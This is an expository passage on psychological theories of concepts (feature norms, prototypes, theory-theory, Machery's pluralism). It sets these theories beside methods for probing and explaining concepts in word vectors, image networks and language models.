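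Two sets of norms can differ even when the method is nearly the same. For the 415 words that appear in both the Cambridge norms and McRae's, Devereux and colleagues calculated how similar each pair of words was in each set. The correlation between the two sets of similarities was only 0.62. Part of the difference comes from which words each set includes. The dandelion was the only flower in McRae's set, so "is a flower" looked like a feature unique to dandelions, but in the Cambridge set daisies and buttercups share it.

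In 1991, Daniel Osherson and colleagues asked people how strongly they associated each of 85 attributes with each of 48 mammals, which produced a table with no empty cells. In 2009, Christoph Lampert and colleagues used a version with 50 animals for Animals with Attributes, a dataset of more than 30,000 photographs. They trained attribute classifiers on photographs of only 40 of the animals, then recognised the other ten by comparing the predicted attributes with the table. As in the bird benchmark, every photograph of a species gets the same attributes. These include "smelly" and "timid", which a classifier can only infer from the kind of animal.

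### One probe for each feature

Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, used norms to test word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the words that occur near it in text. For each feature, they labelled a word 1 if people had listed the feature for it and 0 if not. They then fitted a logistic regression:

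P(feature | word) = σ(w · x)

Here x is the word's vector, w is a list of weights for the feature, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. They scored each probe by its F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the proportion of marked words that have the feature, and R is the proportion of words with the feature that the probe marks. If a probe for "yellow" marks ten words, six of them correctly, and twelve words in all have the feature, then P is 0.6, R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.55.

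In two of the three sets of vectors tested on the Cambridge norms, probes for what a thing is or does scored higher than probes for how it looks, sounds or feels. In the third, probes for functions scored lower than probes for perceptual features. Scores also varied a lot within each type. Probes for "has whiskers" and "is juicy" did well, while those for "is triangular", "is curved" and "is chewy" did poorly.

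A probe may score highly only because it has learned a broader category. If most things with a beak are birds, a probe can find them by detecting birds. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, therefore compared probes with a simpler method, which averages the vectors of the words known to have a property and picks the words nearest to that average. They tested each word with a probe trained on all the others. If the probe succeeds where the simpler method fails, the vectors probably encode the property even for things that are otherwise dissimilar.

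They also replaced the blanks in the norms with checked answers, because a feature that people didn't list may still be true. For example, people had listed "is a bird" for the falcon but not "is an animal". The last column below shows what a probe would score by always answering yes, calculated from the numbers of positive and negative examples.

| Property | Nearest to the average | Logistic regression | Small neural network | Always yes |
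|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in cooking | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Dangerous | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Has wheels | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Black | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Yellow | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Red | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens cautiously conclude that word vectors represent how things interact with the world better than they represent colour. The contrast is weaker when the scores are compared with those from always answering yes, because most of the examples for "dangerous" were positive. The best probe for "dangerous" closes about half of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, compared with two fifths for yellow and one fifth for red. The score for black is probably inflated, because many of the positive examples were animals and most of the negative ones were not. Individual cases are more convincing. The probes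 correctly classified a unicycle as having wheels and a sled as not having them. They also classified cocaine as dangerous, although its vector is far from those of the weapons that dominate the category.

### Newer networks

Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) repeated the test in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, using newer networks, 278 of McRae's features and the 1,854 THINGS objects. They represented each object either by its name or by the average activations for its photographs, and tested each probe on objects left out of its training data. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, minus the score expected from guessing at the feature's actual frequency.

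| Network | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP with random weights | Photographs | 15.4 |
| GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014 | Words | 39.1 |
| Swin-V2, trained on images alone | Photographs | 47.0 |
| Gemma, a language model | Words in sentences | 49.8 |
| SigLIP, trained on images with captions | Photographs | 50.1 |

Gemma scored about 11 points higher than the word vectors. Swin-V2 nearly matched Gemma despite having no training on text. The better image networks did well even on features that a photograph can't show, such as how something tastes.

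Oneata and colleagues suggest that the probes may again be detecting broader categories. Everything that "tastes sweet" is food, and food is easy to recognise in a photograph, so a probe for "tastes sweet" or "tastes good" may be detecting food. In most networks, probes did better on features whose objects mostly belong to one broad category, with correlations of up to 0.59.

Researchers usually cannot probe the activations of the strongest commercial models, but they can ask these models the same questions they ask people. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared ratings of 4,442 words from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human ratings. Both models' ratings agreed strongly with human ratings on dimensions such as emotion, but less well on sensory and motor dimensions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which the study links to GPT-4's training on images.

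Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list properties of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four types: sensory or motor experience, emotions and internal states, social content, and verbal association. For each type, they calculated the correlation across the nouns between its share of a model's answers and its share of people's answers. The best model's correlation averaged 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models did no better. The people had answered in German and the models in English, but a second set of norms gave a similar result.

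When the same models rated how strongly words relate to dimensions such as colour or emotion, the best correlation was 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Chlapanis and colleagues also found units in sparse autoencoders for two Gemma models whose activations correlated with human ratings on most dimensions, at about 0.6 to 0.8. The models evidently have much of this information but don't include it when they list properties freely. Asking a model for its concepts may therefore give different results from probing its activations.

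### What people leave out

People's lists are also incomplete. Every dog has a liver, but people are much more likely to mention its tail. They tend to give features that distinguish a thing from others, perhaps because they take this to be the task. McRae's norms list teeth as a feature of tigers but not of cats. An analyst who treats every blank as a "no" will mark a probe wrong for predicting that cats have teeth. Lucy and Gauthier think such omissions may have made the word vectors they tested look worse than they were.

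Oneata and colleagues filled the blanks by asking the language model GPT-4o whether each feature was a common trait of each object. The number of objects marked as tasting good rose from 28 to 335, and the number marked as laying eggs rose from 39 to 83, though the new list of objects was more than three times as long.

Norms also miss what people can't easily put into words. People can recognise many animals by the way they move, but a feature list rarely describes movement in more detail than "a frog jumps". A network might represent these movements well, but no probe based on the norms would reveal it.

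Language and culture affect the lists too. The Cambridge team left out "chickadee" and "caribou" because few Britons know them. But the similarities people see may vary less than the words in their lists. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, took features of 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians from Belgian norms collected in Dutch. Distances based on these features accounted for 96% of the variation in distances based on Americans' similarity choices. Most of that variation is probably the difference between tools and animals, which people in any culture would notice, so the result doesn't show that Belgians and Americans would list the same features.

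### Lists written by language models

A language model can produce norms for many more words than a team of psychologists can. Hansen and Hebart (2022), in *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, showed GPT-3 three examples from McRae's norms and asked it for the properties of each THINGS object. They ran this 30 times with different examples, to imitate 30 participants, and dropped features that rarely came up for an object, which left about 67 features per object. On the 317 objects that all three sets of norms share, similarities based on GPT-3's features correlated at 0.62 with people's similarity judgments, compared with 0.63 for the Cambridge norms and 0.56 for McRae's. Hansen and Hebart warn that GPT-3 may have imitated the kind of list in the examples.

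*AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee et al., 2025) takes its features from people and uses models only to check where else those features apply. Fifty people listed features of 786 things, and the team kept about 8,200 of these. The language model Flan-T5 then judged every remaining pair of a thing and a feature, and GPT-4o rechecked the pairs that Flan-T5 had accepted. The resulting norms, NOVA, have about 700 features per thing instead of 20. For example, typical norms list a long neck only for giraffes, swans and a few other things, but most people agree, when asked, that a beer bottle and a cello have one too.

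Some of the added features may be false. Flan-T5 tended to answer "true" too often, and its provisional answers alone come to about 680 per thing. So either GPT-4o rejected very few of them or the average of 700 doesn't reflect its checks. Still, NOVA did well in a test where 31 students chose which of two things was more similar to a third. The test used only cases where NOVA and the original lists gave opposite answers, such as whether an accordion is more like a flute or a geyser, and the majority of students agreed with NOVA in 86% of them. The team picked the cases where the two sets disagreed most, so this result doesn't mean that the original lists are usually wrong.

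Model-written lists are also common in concept bottleneck models. In 2023, Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 which features are most important for recognising each class, what people usually see around it and which broader categories it belongs to. They removed phrases that were too long or too similar to a class name or to each other. They then used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to help score the attributes in each photograph, so nobody had to annotate the photographs. The first question favours distinguishing features, which people also favour. Unlike NOVA, the method has no step in which people check whether the features are true.

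Higher accuracy is weak evidence that such a list is good. In 2023, Karsten Roth and colleagues studied a related method, which sorts photographs by how well they match a class name plus a description written by GPT-3. Random words or characters worked about as well as the descriptions.

### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

Martin Hebart and colleagues found a way to study what people notice about objects without asking for a list of features. They showed people three THINGS objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. According to Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, 12,340 people made 4.7 million such choices. Hebart's method gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative and most of them close to zero, that best predicts the choices. If the objects i, j and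 k have the lists xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ, the probability that a person picks k is

P(k) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

Suppose there are two dimensions, which turn out to represent vehicles and redness. A fire engine is at (1.5, 1), a bus at (1.5, 0) and a strawberry at (0, 1.5). The dot products are 2.25 for the fire engine and the bus, 1.5 for the fire engine and the strawberry, and 0 for the bus and the strawberry. The model predicts that 63% of people will pick the strawberry as the odd one out, 30% the bus and 7% the fire engine.

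The full set of choices gave 66 dimensions. People have to name them afterwards, as they do with the directions that ICE finds. Unlike norms, the method can therefore pick up a similarity that nobody has a word for. But the dimensions it finds depend on which objects people compare. If the set has few sparrows in it, the method would miss a dimension that matters only for telling sparrows apart.

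Networks can do the same odd-one-out task. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which finds the two photographs with the most similar activations and counts the third as the odd one out. Florian Mahner and colleagues derived dimensions from a network's choices and compared them with people's. According to Oneata and colleagues' summary, the main dimensions overlap, but people rely more on meaning, and image networks more on appearance and on many dimensions that people can't interpret. Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices from a language model and from a model that also takes images. They obtained 66 dimensions for each, many of them easy to interpret, and the objects formed groups similar to those in the human data.

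Studdiford and colleagues gave 77 open models a version of the task with 128 objects. Models trained to follow instructions matched people better, while the number of parameters mattered little. The study used the models' answers rather than their activations, so part of the difference could come from how well a model understands the question.

### Definitions, prototypes and columns

The same norm table can be used with different theories of concepts. We can define "turtle" by requiring every feature that at least five people listed for it. A brown turtle would then not count as a turtle, because "green" is on the list. If we raise the cutoff to 20 people, only the shell remains, and a snail counts as a turtle. We can instead use the features as a prototype and score each animal by adding up the mentions of the features it has. A brown turtle that swims scores 41 (23 for the shell and 18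 for swimming), a green frog that swims scores 26 (18 for swimming and 8 for being green), and a snail scores 23 for its shell. A threshold of 30 therefore classifies all three correctly.

Production frequency counts the people who mentioned a feature, unlike the weights in family resemblance, which count the members that have it. Only two people mentioned a turtle's head, although every turtle has one. The rows for the robin, the eagle and the penguin could also serve as the stored members of "bird" in an exemplar model, although each row summarises a species rather than an individual bird. None of these uses would show how features depend on each other, because the table doesn't record facts such as that a shell protects a turtle.

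Probing usually uses the table's columns rather than its rows. The column for "is dangerous" lists things that have the property, so it serves as a set of examples but doesn't specify what makes them dangerous. Sommerauer and Fokkens tried two ways of applying such a set to new words. The first was to pick the words nearest to the average of the examples' vectors, which is close to using a prototype, and it mostly found weapons. The second was to use probes, which also found drugs and the rhinoceros. This suggests that the word vectors of dangerous things share something that their average does not capture.

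## Concepts as parts of theories and what a vector leaves out

According to theory-theory, the concept of a turtle includes the fact that its shell protects it, which feature norms leave out. Of the four theories, this one fits concept vectors, regions and attribute lists least well, because they store features, examples or summaries without reasons.

### Why similarity needs help

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* contrasts otters, which form a sensible category, with things within 100 feet of the Eiffel Tower, which don't. Otters resemble each other, but the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that any two things resemble each other in endless ways. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kg, both weigh less than 10,001 kg, and neither can hear well. So similarity can't explain why otters form a sensible category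 until something determines which features count and how much. Medin later pointed out that a zebra is more similar to a barber's pole than to a horse if "striped" has enough weight.

Murphy and Medin answered that people use what they know to choose the features. If a guest at a party jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, we conclude that he is drunk because drunkenness would explain the jump, even though jumping into pools is not a feature we associate with drunk people. Explanations also connect a category's features to each other. For example, a sports car's engine explains its speed and noise, and its speed helps explain its price.

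Similarity theorists can reply that the weights come from statistics, so fur deserves a high weight if it reliably indicates a cat. Bloch-Mullins (2018), in *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality*, answers that fur distinguishes cats from birds but not from dogs, so its weight depends on what else we are considering. Different sets of features may also sort the same things equally well. Early numerical taxonomists tried to classify organisms by all their biological features with equal weights, and found no limit to the ways an organism could be divided into features. But Bloch-Mullins also argues that theories of concepts based on causal knowledge need a notion of similarity. Knowing that wings make flight possible, for instance, doesn't determine how much a limb must resemble a wing before that knowledge applies to it.

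Training solves the selection problem differently for a neural network, by favouring features that help with its task. These may be any features that predict the label, even if they explain nothing about the things in the category.

Learning experiments support Murphy and Medin. People found a category of vehicles much easier to learn when its features made sense together ("made in Norway", "heavily insulated", "drives on glaciers") than when they were unrelated. When people could sort the items freely, they tended to group vehicles from the coherent category together even if the vehicles shared only one feature.

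### Raccoons, pizzas and viruses

Keil's 1989 studies tested whether children put causal knowledge above appearance. In one story, an animal looked and acted like a horse, but people later discovered that it had cow insides, cow parents and cow babies. Five-year-olds thought it was a horse, seven-year-olds were more likely to say it was a cow, and adults were nearly certain it was a cow. In another story, someone dyed a raccoon to look like a skunk and operated on it so that it gave off a foul smell. Five-year-olds thought it had become a skunk, seven-year-olds were more reluctant to say so, and nine-year-olds were almost sure it was still a raccoon.

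Even the youngest children did more than match appearances. A costume persuaded them less than a permanent change did, and children of every age resisted the idea that an animal could become a plant. But they readily accepted that someone could turn a coffee pot into a bird feeder. A prototype theorist can account for the older children's answers by giving parentage a very large weight, but nothing in the prototype explains why that weight should be large for raccoons and zero for coffee pots.

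In the same year, Lance Rips asked people about a round object three inches across, larger than a quarter (the American 25-cent coin) and smaller than a pizza. Most people judged it more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza, because they know that the mint makes all quarters the same size, while pizzas can be any size. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, since a prototype model that divides distances by each category's spread also predicts "pizza", as it predicted "watermelon" for the sphere. In 1994, Edward Smith and Steven Sloman found that judgments of similarity and category membership differed only when people had to think aloud as they decided.

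Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues compared how much shared causes and shared effects influence people's judgments of similarity. In one test, people learned about a patient with a cough caused by a certain virus. They judged a patient with the same virus and a runny nose to be more similar to the first patient than one with a cough from a different virus. In another test, the original case had one cause and two effects. Most people grouped it with a case that shared only the cause rather than one that shared both effects, which is the opposite of what counting shared features would predict.

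### What counts as a theory

Keil called the question of what distinguishes theories from other bodies of knowledge "the single most important problem for future research". This matters because theory-theory predicts very little if every belief about otters counts as part of a theory of otters.

Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff replied in 1997 that a theory must posit causes that go beyond the evidence, predict cases it was not designed for, explain what happens, and change when enough evidence goes against it. These conditions are precise enough to test, but what most people know about turtles may not meet them. Psychological essentialism, which Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed in 1989, attributes less knowledge to people. It holds that people believe something hidden makes a tiger a tiger and produces its stripes, even if they don't know what it is. The philosopher Michael Strevens has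 objected that a belief that being a tiger causes stripes is enough to explain the experimental results, without any belief in an essence.

The most precise reply is to represent a concept as a causal model, a set of features connected by arrows. Each arrow means that one feature causes another or makes it more likely. In a causal model of a car, for example, arrows run from the engine and the wheels to being drivable, and from the engine to noise.

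Theory-theory also has to explain how a concept can survive a change of theory. Suppose someone gives up the belief that atoms are indivisible. If the old theory fixed their concept of an atom, they now have a different concept and can no longer state the belief they rejected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weak version of theory-theory that avoids this problem. In this version, concepts are terms that occur in theories, but their identity doesn't depend on those theories. In a stronger version, a concept is itself a small theory.

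### A sum of marks and a function of marks

In 1874, Lotze made a similar point about features, which he called marks. As Otsuka explains, Lotze rejected the formula S = a + b + c + d for a concept S and proposed S = F(a, b, c, …), in which the marks constrain one another. The anatomist Georges Cuvier had already treated this kind of dependence among an animal's parts as a law of biology.

A small causal model shows what a sum leaves out. Suppose that 75% of the birds in an invented group have large wings. Large wings cause flight with probability 0.75, and other causes, such as a light body, cause it with probability 0.2. A bird with large wings then flies with probability 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8, and a bird with small wings flies with probability 0.2.

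| Wings | Flies | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | 60% |
| Large | No | 15% |
| Small | Yes | 5% |
| Small | No | 20% |

Bob Rehder proposed in 2003 that people judge how well something fits a category by how likely the category's causal model is to produce it. A bird that lacks only the effect (15% likely) would then be a better member than one that lacks only the cause (5%), as Ahn found. A bird that lacks both (20%) would be better still, because small wings and not flying go together.

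No weighted sum gives this ranking. For a bird with neither feature to score above the birds with only one, both weights would have to be negative, but then the bird with both would score lowest instead of highest. So a direction or a linear label layer over these two features can't represent the category, but a region can, as with the black and white shapes.

But even the right region doesn't show which feature is the cause. Suppose that flying makes wings grow instead. If 65% of the birds fly, and large wings are found in 92% of the birds that fly and 43% of the others, the table is the same. The two models' predictions differ only when someone intervenes. If we shrink every bird's wings, 20% of the birds can fly under the first model and 65% under the second. Lotze's function has the same limitation if it is just an equation. In Otsuka's example of the circle x² + y² = 1, the values of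 x and y constrain each other, but neither causes the other.

### Signs of membership

A raccoon's mask is a sign that it is a raccoon, but if the older children in Keil's studies are right, its parentage is what makes it one. Most explanations of networks don't distinguish evidence that something belongs to a category from what makes it a member. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* traces this to a missing level of explanation. It borrows a scheme from the philosophy of science in which a full scientific explanation connects five levels: theory, model, kind, entity and data. A theory justifies a model of how kinds are related, particular entities belong to the kinds, and data record the entities. A network trained on labelled photographs learns associations between kinds and data, such as between "zebra" and certain pixels, without a theory to justify them.

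The review sorted nine papers published between 2018 and September 2021 by the levels their explanations connected. Some explained a decision by linking a kind to data, and others by linking data to a model of the decision process, such as a decision tree, but none used a theory. In one paper, a network's classification of a picture as a bedroom rather than a stable depended on a bed and a person. This is informative about the network but doesn't explain what makes a room a bedroom. Another method ranked players' jerseys as more important than the ball for recognising basketball. If every stop sign in the training photographs is on a pole, a method for identifying necessary features may include the pole.

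Nine papers are a small sample, and the search included only papers with "understandable" within three words of "concept". The review also proposes that an expert supply the missing causal knowledge, while other researchers have tried to build it into the explanations.

### Whose causes an explanation describes

In 2019, Yash Goyal and colleagues, including Been Kim, defined the causal concept effect of a concept c on a network's output f(x):

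effect = E[f(x) | do(c = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(c = 0)]

E stands for the average, and "do" means that someone sets the concept rather than observing it. If a network gives an average zebra probability of 0.7 when we add stripes to photographs and 0.2 when we remove them, the effect of stripes is 0.5. This is a causal claim about the network, and its accuracy depends on the editing. Goyal and colleagues edited images with a generator that learned from data. If the generator adds dry grass along with the stripes, the measured effect includes the effect of the grass. In 2022, Eldar Abraham and colleagues instead had people rewrite restaurant reviews to change one aspect, such as the food. Neither approach describes how the concepts affect each other.

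Some bottleneck models learn a graph that does. In a design that Gabriele Dominici and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model predicts some concepts from others along the arrows of the graph, so correcting one concept also changes those that depend on it. The arrows accurately describe the network's own steps, because the network has to follow them, but they may still be wrong about the world. In 2025, Giovanni De Felice and colleagues proposed a bottleneck whose graph is meant to match real causes and is drawn partly from data and partly from background knowledge such as scientific literature. Data alone may not be enough because, as in the bird example, the same table fits arrows in either direction.

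*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) explains existing networks with a causal graph over named concepts and a generator that edits photographs to match new concept values. The generator takes the concept values and everything else in the photograph as inputs, and the network gives its answer for the resulting image. The method then calculates how often changing a concept would be enough to change that answer.

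They tried this on a network that classifies celebrities in photographs as young or old. Giving grey hair to people it had classified as young changed its answer to "old" in 32% of cases (58% for men and 18% for women). Adding glasses did so in 0.2%, and making the person old in 97%. This is much like Keil's transformation task. Dyeing someone's hair grey doesn't make them older, but the network often changed its answer, as the five-year-olds did with the dyed raccoon. The network had only the photograph, whereas the children also knew the animal's history.

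The graph matters when one concept affects others. For a second network, which judges attractiveness, adding makeup changed the answer from "not attractive" to "attractive" for 41% of the young women without it. The figure was 35% when the calculation treated the concepts as independent, ignoring how makeup alters the look of the nose and eyebrows. The results also differed sharply from TCAV's. With TCAV, a small step towards "arched eyebrows" raised the attractiveness score in 99.5% of the women's photographs, but adding arched eyebrows alone changed the answer in only 3.4%. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV's direction picked up other features that tend to accompany arched eyebrows. The two figures also measure different things, because TCAV counts even a tiny rise in the score, whether or not the answer changes.

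They intend the graph to describe the world, but they learned most of it from the dataset's labels and had a language model choose the directions of the arrows. One arrow runs from gender to smiling, which they admit could reflect how the photographs were selected. The generator can also make a person who is close to old look slightly older or younger, even when the edit concerns something other than age.

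*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) distinguishes the factors in the world that produce an input, the concepts a particular person uses, and the network's own variables. In the simplest case, a network variable is aligned with a person's concept if it responds only to that concept and its average value always rises or always falls as the concept increases.

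Marconato and colleagues give the example of a piece of metal that changes colour when it is hot. Suppose a network has one variable aligned with temperature and another aligned with colour. Heating the metal changes both variables, because the input changes. But if an analyst raises only the temperature variable inside the network, the colour variable may stay the same, because nothing in the network connects the two. Two perfectly aligned vectors can therefore leave out a person's knowledge that heat changes colour. Marconato and colleagues report no experiments, and they say no existing measure of alignment suits concepts that affect each other.

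| Approach | What the causal structure describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Causal concept effect | The network's response to edited inputs | Edits made by a generator or by people |
| Dominici's bottleneck | The network's own steps | Training, or a graph that people supply |
| De Felice's bottleneck | The world, as far as the graph is right | Data and background knowledge |
| Bjøru and colleagues | The world for links among concepts, the network for its answers | Dataset labels, a language model and the designers |
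| Marconato and colleagues | The world, the person and the network, each separately | Assumed in the theory |

### Kind reasoning in language models

Language models learn from text that contains many explanations, so they might acquire something like a theory without any such graph. In 2023, Siying Zhang and colleagues gave language models versions of the transformation task that varied what a thing looked like, what it was made of and what it was for. Purpose influenced the models' answers most, followed by material and then appearance. The models also agreed well with people in earlier essentialism studies that varied a thing's purpose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language alone may be enough to produce essentialist beliefs.

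Keil's stories are famous, however, and descriptions of them are probably in models' training data, so a model that outputs "raccoon" may be reproducing the usual answer. New kinds of thing and new transformations are a better test, because the training data can't contain the answers.

Other tests examine how far people extend a new fact. By 30 months, children who learn a fact about one insect will extend it to a different-looking insect if both are called "bugs", rather than to a leaf that looks like the first insect. In a 2024 paper, Simon Han and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on a range of such inferences. GPT-4 mostly showed the same patterns as people, but it failed to show one in which an additional example makes people less confident. For instance, people who learn that crows and peacocks share a property can become less sure that all birds have it when they learn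 that rabbits have it too, because the property no longer seems specific to birds.

In 2025, Hanna Dettki, Rehder and colleagues tested causal reasoning with problems in which two causes share an effect. GPT-3.5 often gave nonsensical answers, while GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini often came closer than people to the correct probabilities. People partly treat causes and effects as merely associated, regardless of which causes which, and these three models did not. But they didn't fully capture explaining away, in which learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely. The problems spelled out the causal links, so they test whether a model can use a causal theory it is given, not whether it applies one unprompted when reasoning about something like a raccoon.

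### Answers and vectors

These answers don't show what a concept vector inside the model encodes. A model might classify the dyed raccoon as a raccoon while a probe for "skunk", trained on ordinary sentences about skunks, gives the story a high score because it mentions a foul smell. The probe would then be responding to signs of a skunk, while the model's answer would depend on other information. A probe could also detect "raccoon" in the activations of a model that answers "skunk".

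In 2024, Juan Diego Rodriguez, Aaron Mueller and Kanishka Misra asked whether a model that learns a new fact about birds extends it to sparrows because sparrows are birds or because the two are similar. The models were most likely to extend a fact when both reasons applied. The researchers also changed the models' activations to find out what the answers depended on, and category membership and similarity were not cleanly separate there either.

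The weak version of theory-theory suggests that some of a network's causal knowledge might be outside its concept vectors. If a vector for "raccoon" is like a term in a theory, the belief that raccoons have raccoon parents could be in the weights of the later layers that use the vector, and an explanation that shows only the vector would miss it. TCAV shows one link of this kind, from the vector to a class score. To look for others, an analyst could shift the activations for the story from "raccoon" towards "skunk" and ask the network about the animal's smell, its parents and its young. If only the answer about the smell changed, the direction would probably encode a skunk's typical features. If the answers about parents and young changed too, later layers would be treating the shift as a change of kind.

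## Whether "concept" names one kind of thing

Different experiments support different theories of concepts. People sort rocks by comparing them with remembered examples, rate birds by their typical features and judge a dyed raccoon by its parentage. Edouard Machery thinks it is a mistake to look for one theory that explains all of this, because the word "concept" covers several kinds of thing with little in common. There is a similar doubt about neural networks when researchers use "the concept of stripes" for a direction, a region and an attribute score.

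### Machery's argument

In a précis of his book *Doing without Concepts*, Machery (2009) defines a concept of dogs, in the psychological sense, as the information about dogs that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default in most higher mental tasks, such as categorising, reasoning and understanding sentences. Information is used by default if it comes to mind without special prompting. For example, most people agree that a cheetah can outrun a man without stopping to think of cheetahs that are a day old or have arthritis. The other things they know about cheetahs are background knowledge, which they can use when the default information isn't enough.

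Machery then claims that a person typically has several such bodies of information about the same category: a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory. Each is a concept in its own right, so most of us have at least three concepts of dogs. A prototype stores statistics about dogs, exemplars store facts about Rover and Fido, and a theory stores causes and functions. People also use them differently. They compare a new animal with a prototype by adding up matching features, and with exemplars by a non-additive rule, such as the multiplication in Medin and Schaffer's model. They use theories in something more like causal reasoning. Machery thinks people probably acquire the three differently too.

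Machery uses "natural kind" to mean a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of some common cause. Water is one, since all samples of it consist of the same molecules. Prototypes, exemplars and theories also share some properties. For instance, people keep them in long-term memory and think with them. But Machery replies that these properties are part of the definition of a concept, so nobody had to discover them. He concludes that concepts are not a natural kind.

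His argument for dropping the word also needs a practical premise, that a science should give up a term that fails to pick out a natural kind unless keeping it clearly does more good than harm. The main harm he sees is that "concept" encourages psychologists to look for properties that all concepts share, and to treat a success for exemplar theory as evidence against prototype theory. He doesn't deny that people have prototypes, exemplars and theories, and he would have psychologists write about those instead.

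### The evidence for several concepts of the same thing

Lawrence Barsalou denied that people store fixed concepts, because their typicality ratings change so much. Machery answers that the ratings vary far more between people than within one person. Two people's ratings correlate at about 0.5, but the same person's ratings on two occasions correlate at about 0.8. One of Barsalou's own experiments also suggests that some information comes to mind in any context. People were equally quick to confirm that skunks stink whether they had read about a skunk's smell or about a skunk under a willow. They were slower to confirm that a roof can be walked on, unless the sentence they had read suggested it.

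Some evidence for different kinds of default information comes from how people extend facts from one category to another. People often rely on how typical the examples are, as similarity theories predict. But when one team asked landscapers, taxonomists and park maintenance workers to judge such inferences about trees, these experts often reasoned about possible causal mechanisms. This supports the view that people use both kinds of information, but the two could still be parts of one concept.

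Machery offers two tests for telling these possibilities apart. Two pieces of information belong to different concepts if retrieving one does not make the other easier to retrieve, or if they lead to conflicting judgments and the person gives neither priority. For example, someone may believe that grandmothers have grey hair and that grandmothers are mothers of parents. The two beliefs conflict when the person meets a young-looking grandmother, but the second overrules the first, so both can belong to one concept.

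Machery reads Barbara Malt's research as showing that people have one concept of water as H₂O and another of water as anything with the typical origin, use and appearance. Machery and Seppälä asked people about pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Depending on the pair, 20% to 80% of people accepted both.

Machery calls this evidence tentative, and the tomato result is especially weak. The phrase "in a sense" prompts people to look for a second meaning, and "fruit" has one meaning in botany and another in cooking. A person could know both meanings without having a prototype of tomatoes that conflicts with a theory of them. Machery also reports that a single process seems to draw on prototypes, exemplars and theories when people combine concepts, which fits his view less well. He acknowledges that psychologists know little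 about when each of the supposed categorisation processes operates, or how people choose between their results.

### One concept with parts, or several concepts

According to hybrid theories, people store several kinds of information, but these are all parts of one concept. In a model from the 1970s by Edward Smith, Edward Shoben and Lance Rips, someone deciding whether a penguin is a bird first compares all the features of penguins with all the features of birds. If that doesn't settle the question, the person compares only the defining features.

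In *The plurality of concepts*, Weiskopf (2009) argues that hybrids are either too small or too large. A hybrid with two parts leaves some of the evidence unexplained, since people also use ideals and causal models. A hybrid that contains everything a person knows about cats won't fit in working memory, which holds a person's current thoughts. A hybrid theorist could answer that people retrieve only the part they need, but Weiskopf thinks this amounts to pluralism, his own view. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to count concepts. Machery's tests might settle it, but the answer would hardly change predictions about how people sort cats. *Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids* tries to combine the two views.

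Weiskopf takes a concept to be any mental representation that a person uses to categorise things and can combine with others into larger thoughts. Several kinds of mental structure fit this description. In his example, Amira remembers many particular cats, knows what cats are usually like, and believes that purring depends on happiness. Whichever part of this information she is using at a given moment is one of her concepts of cats.

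Whether people use remembered examples or a prototype depends on the task and on how they learned the category. Whittlesea and colleagues showed people two items and asked which one belonged to a category. People relied on remembered examples when the items were side by side and on a prototype when they were in a column. In experiments by Yamauchi and Markman, people who learned categories by classifying items remembered particular members, especially exceptions, while those who learned by inferring missing features acquired prototypes.

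Weiskopf agrees with Machery about most of this evidence but wants to keep the word "concept". He compares concepts to animals, which are one kind even though they include octopuses and roundworms, and he lists generalisations that hold for every type of concept. For example, Amira can infer from "Sophie is a black cat" that Sophie is a cat, whichever of her cat concepts she uses. When people combine concepts, they also use whatever information helps. They may know that wooden spoons are usually large because they remember some, and guess that a Harvard graduate who became a carpenter isn't materialistic because they have a rough theory of such people.

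The inference about Sophie only weakly supports Weiskopf's view. It depends on the position of "cat" in the thought, so it may illustrate a generalisation about mental symbols rather than bodies of information. Concept combination is a better example, because Machery accepts that a single process draws on all three kinds of information.

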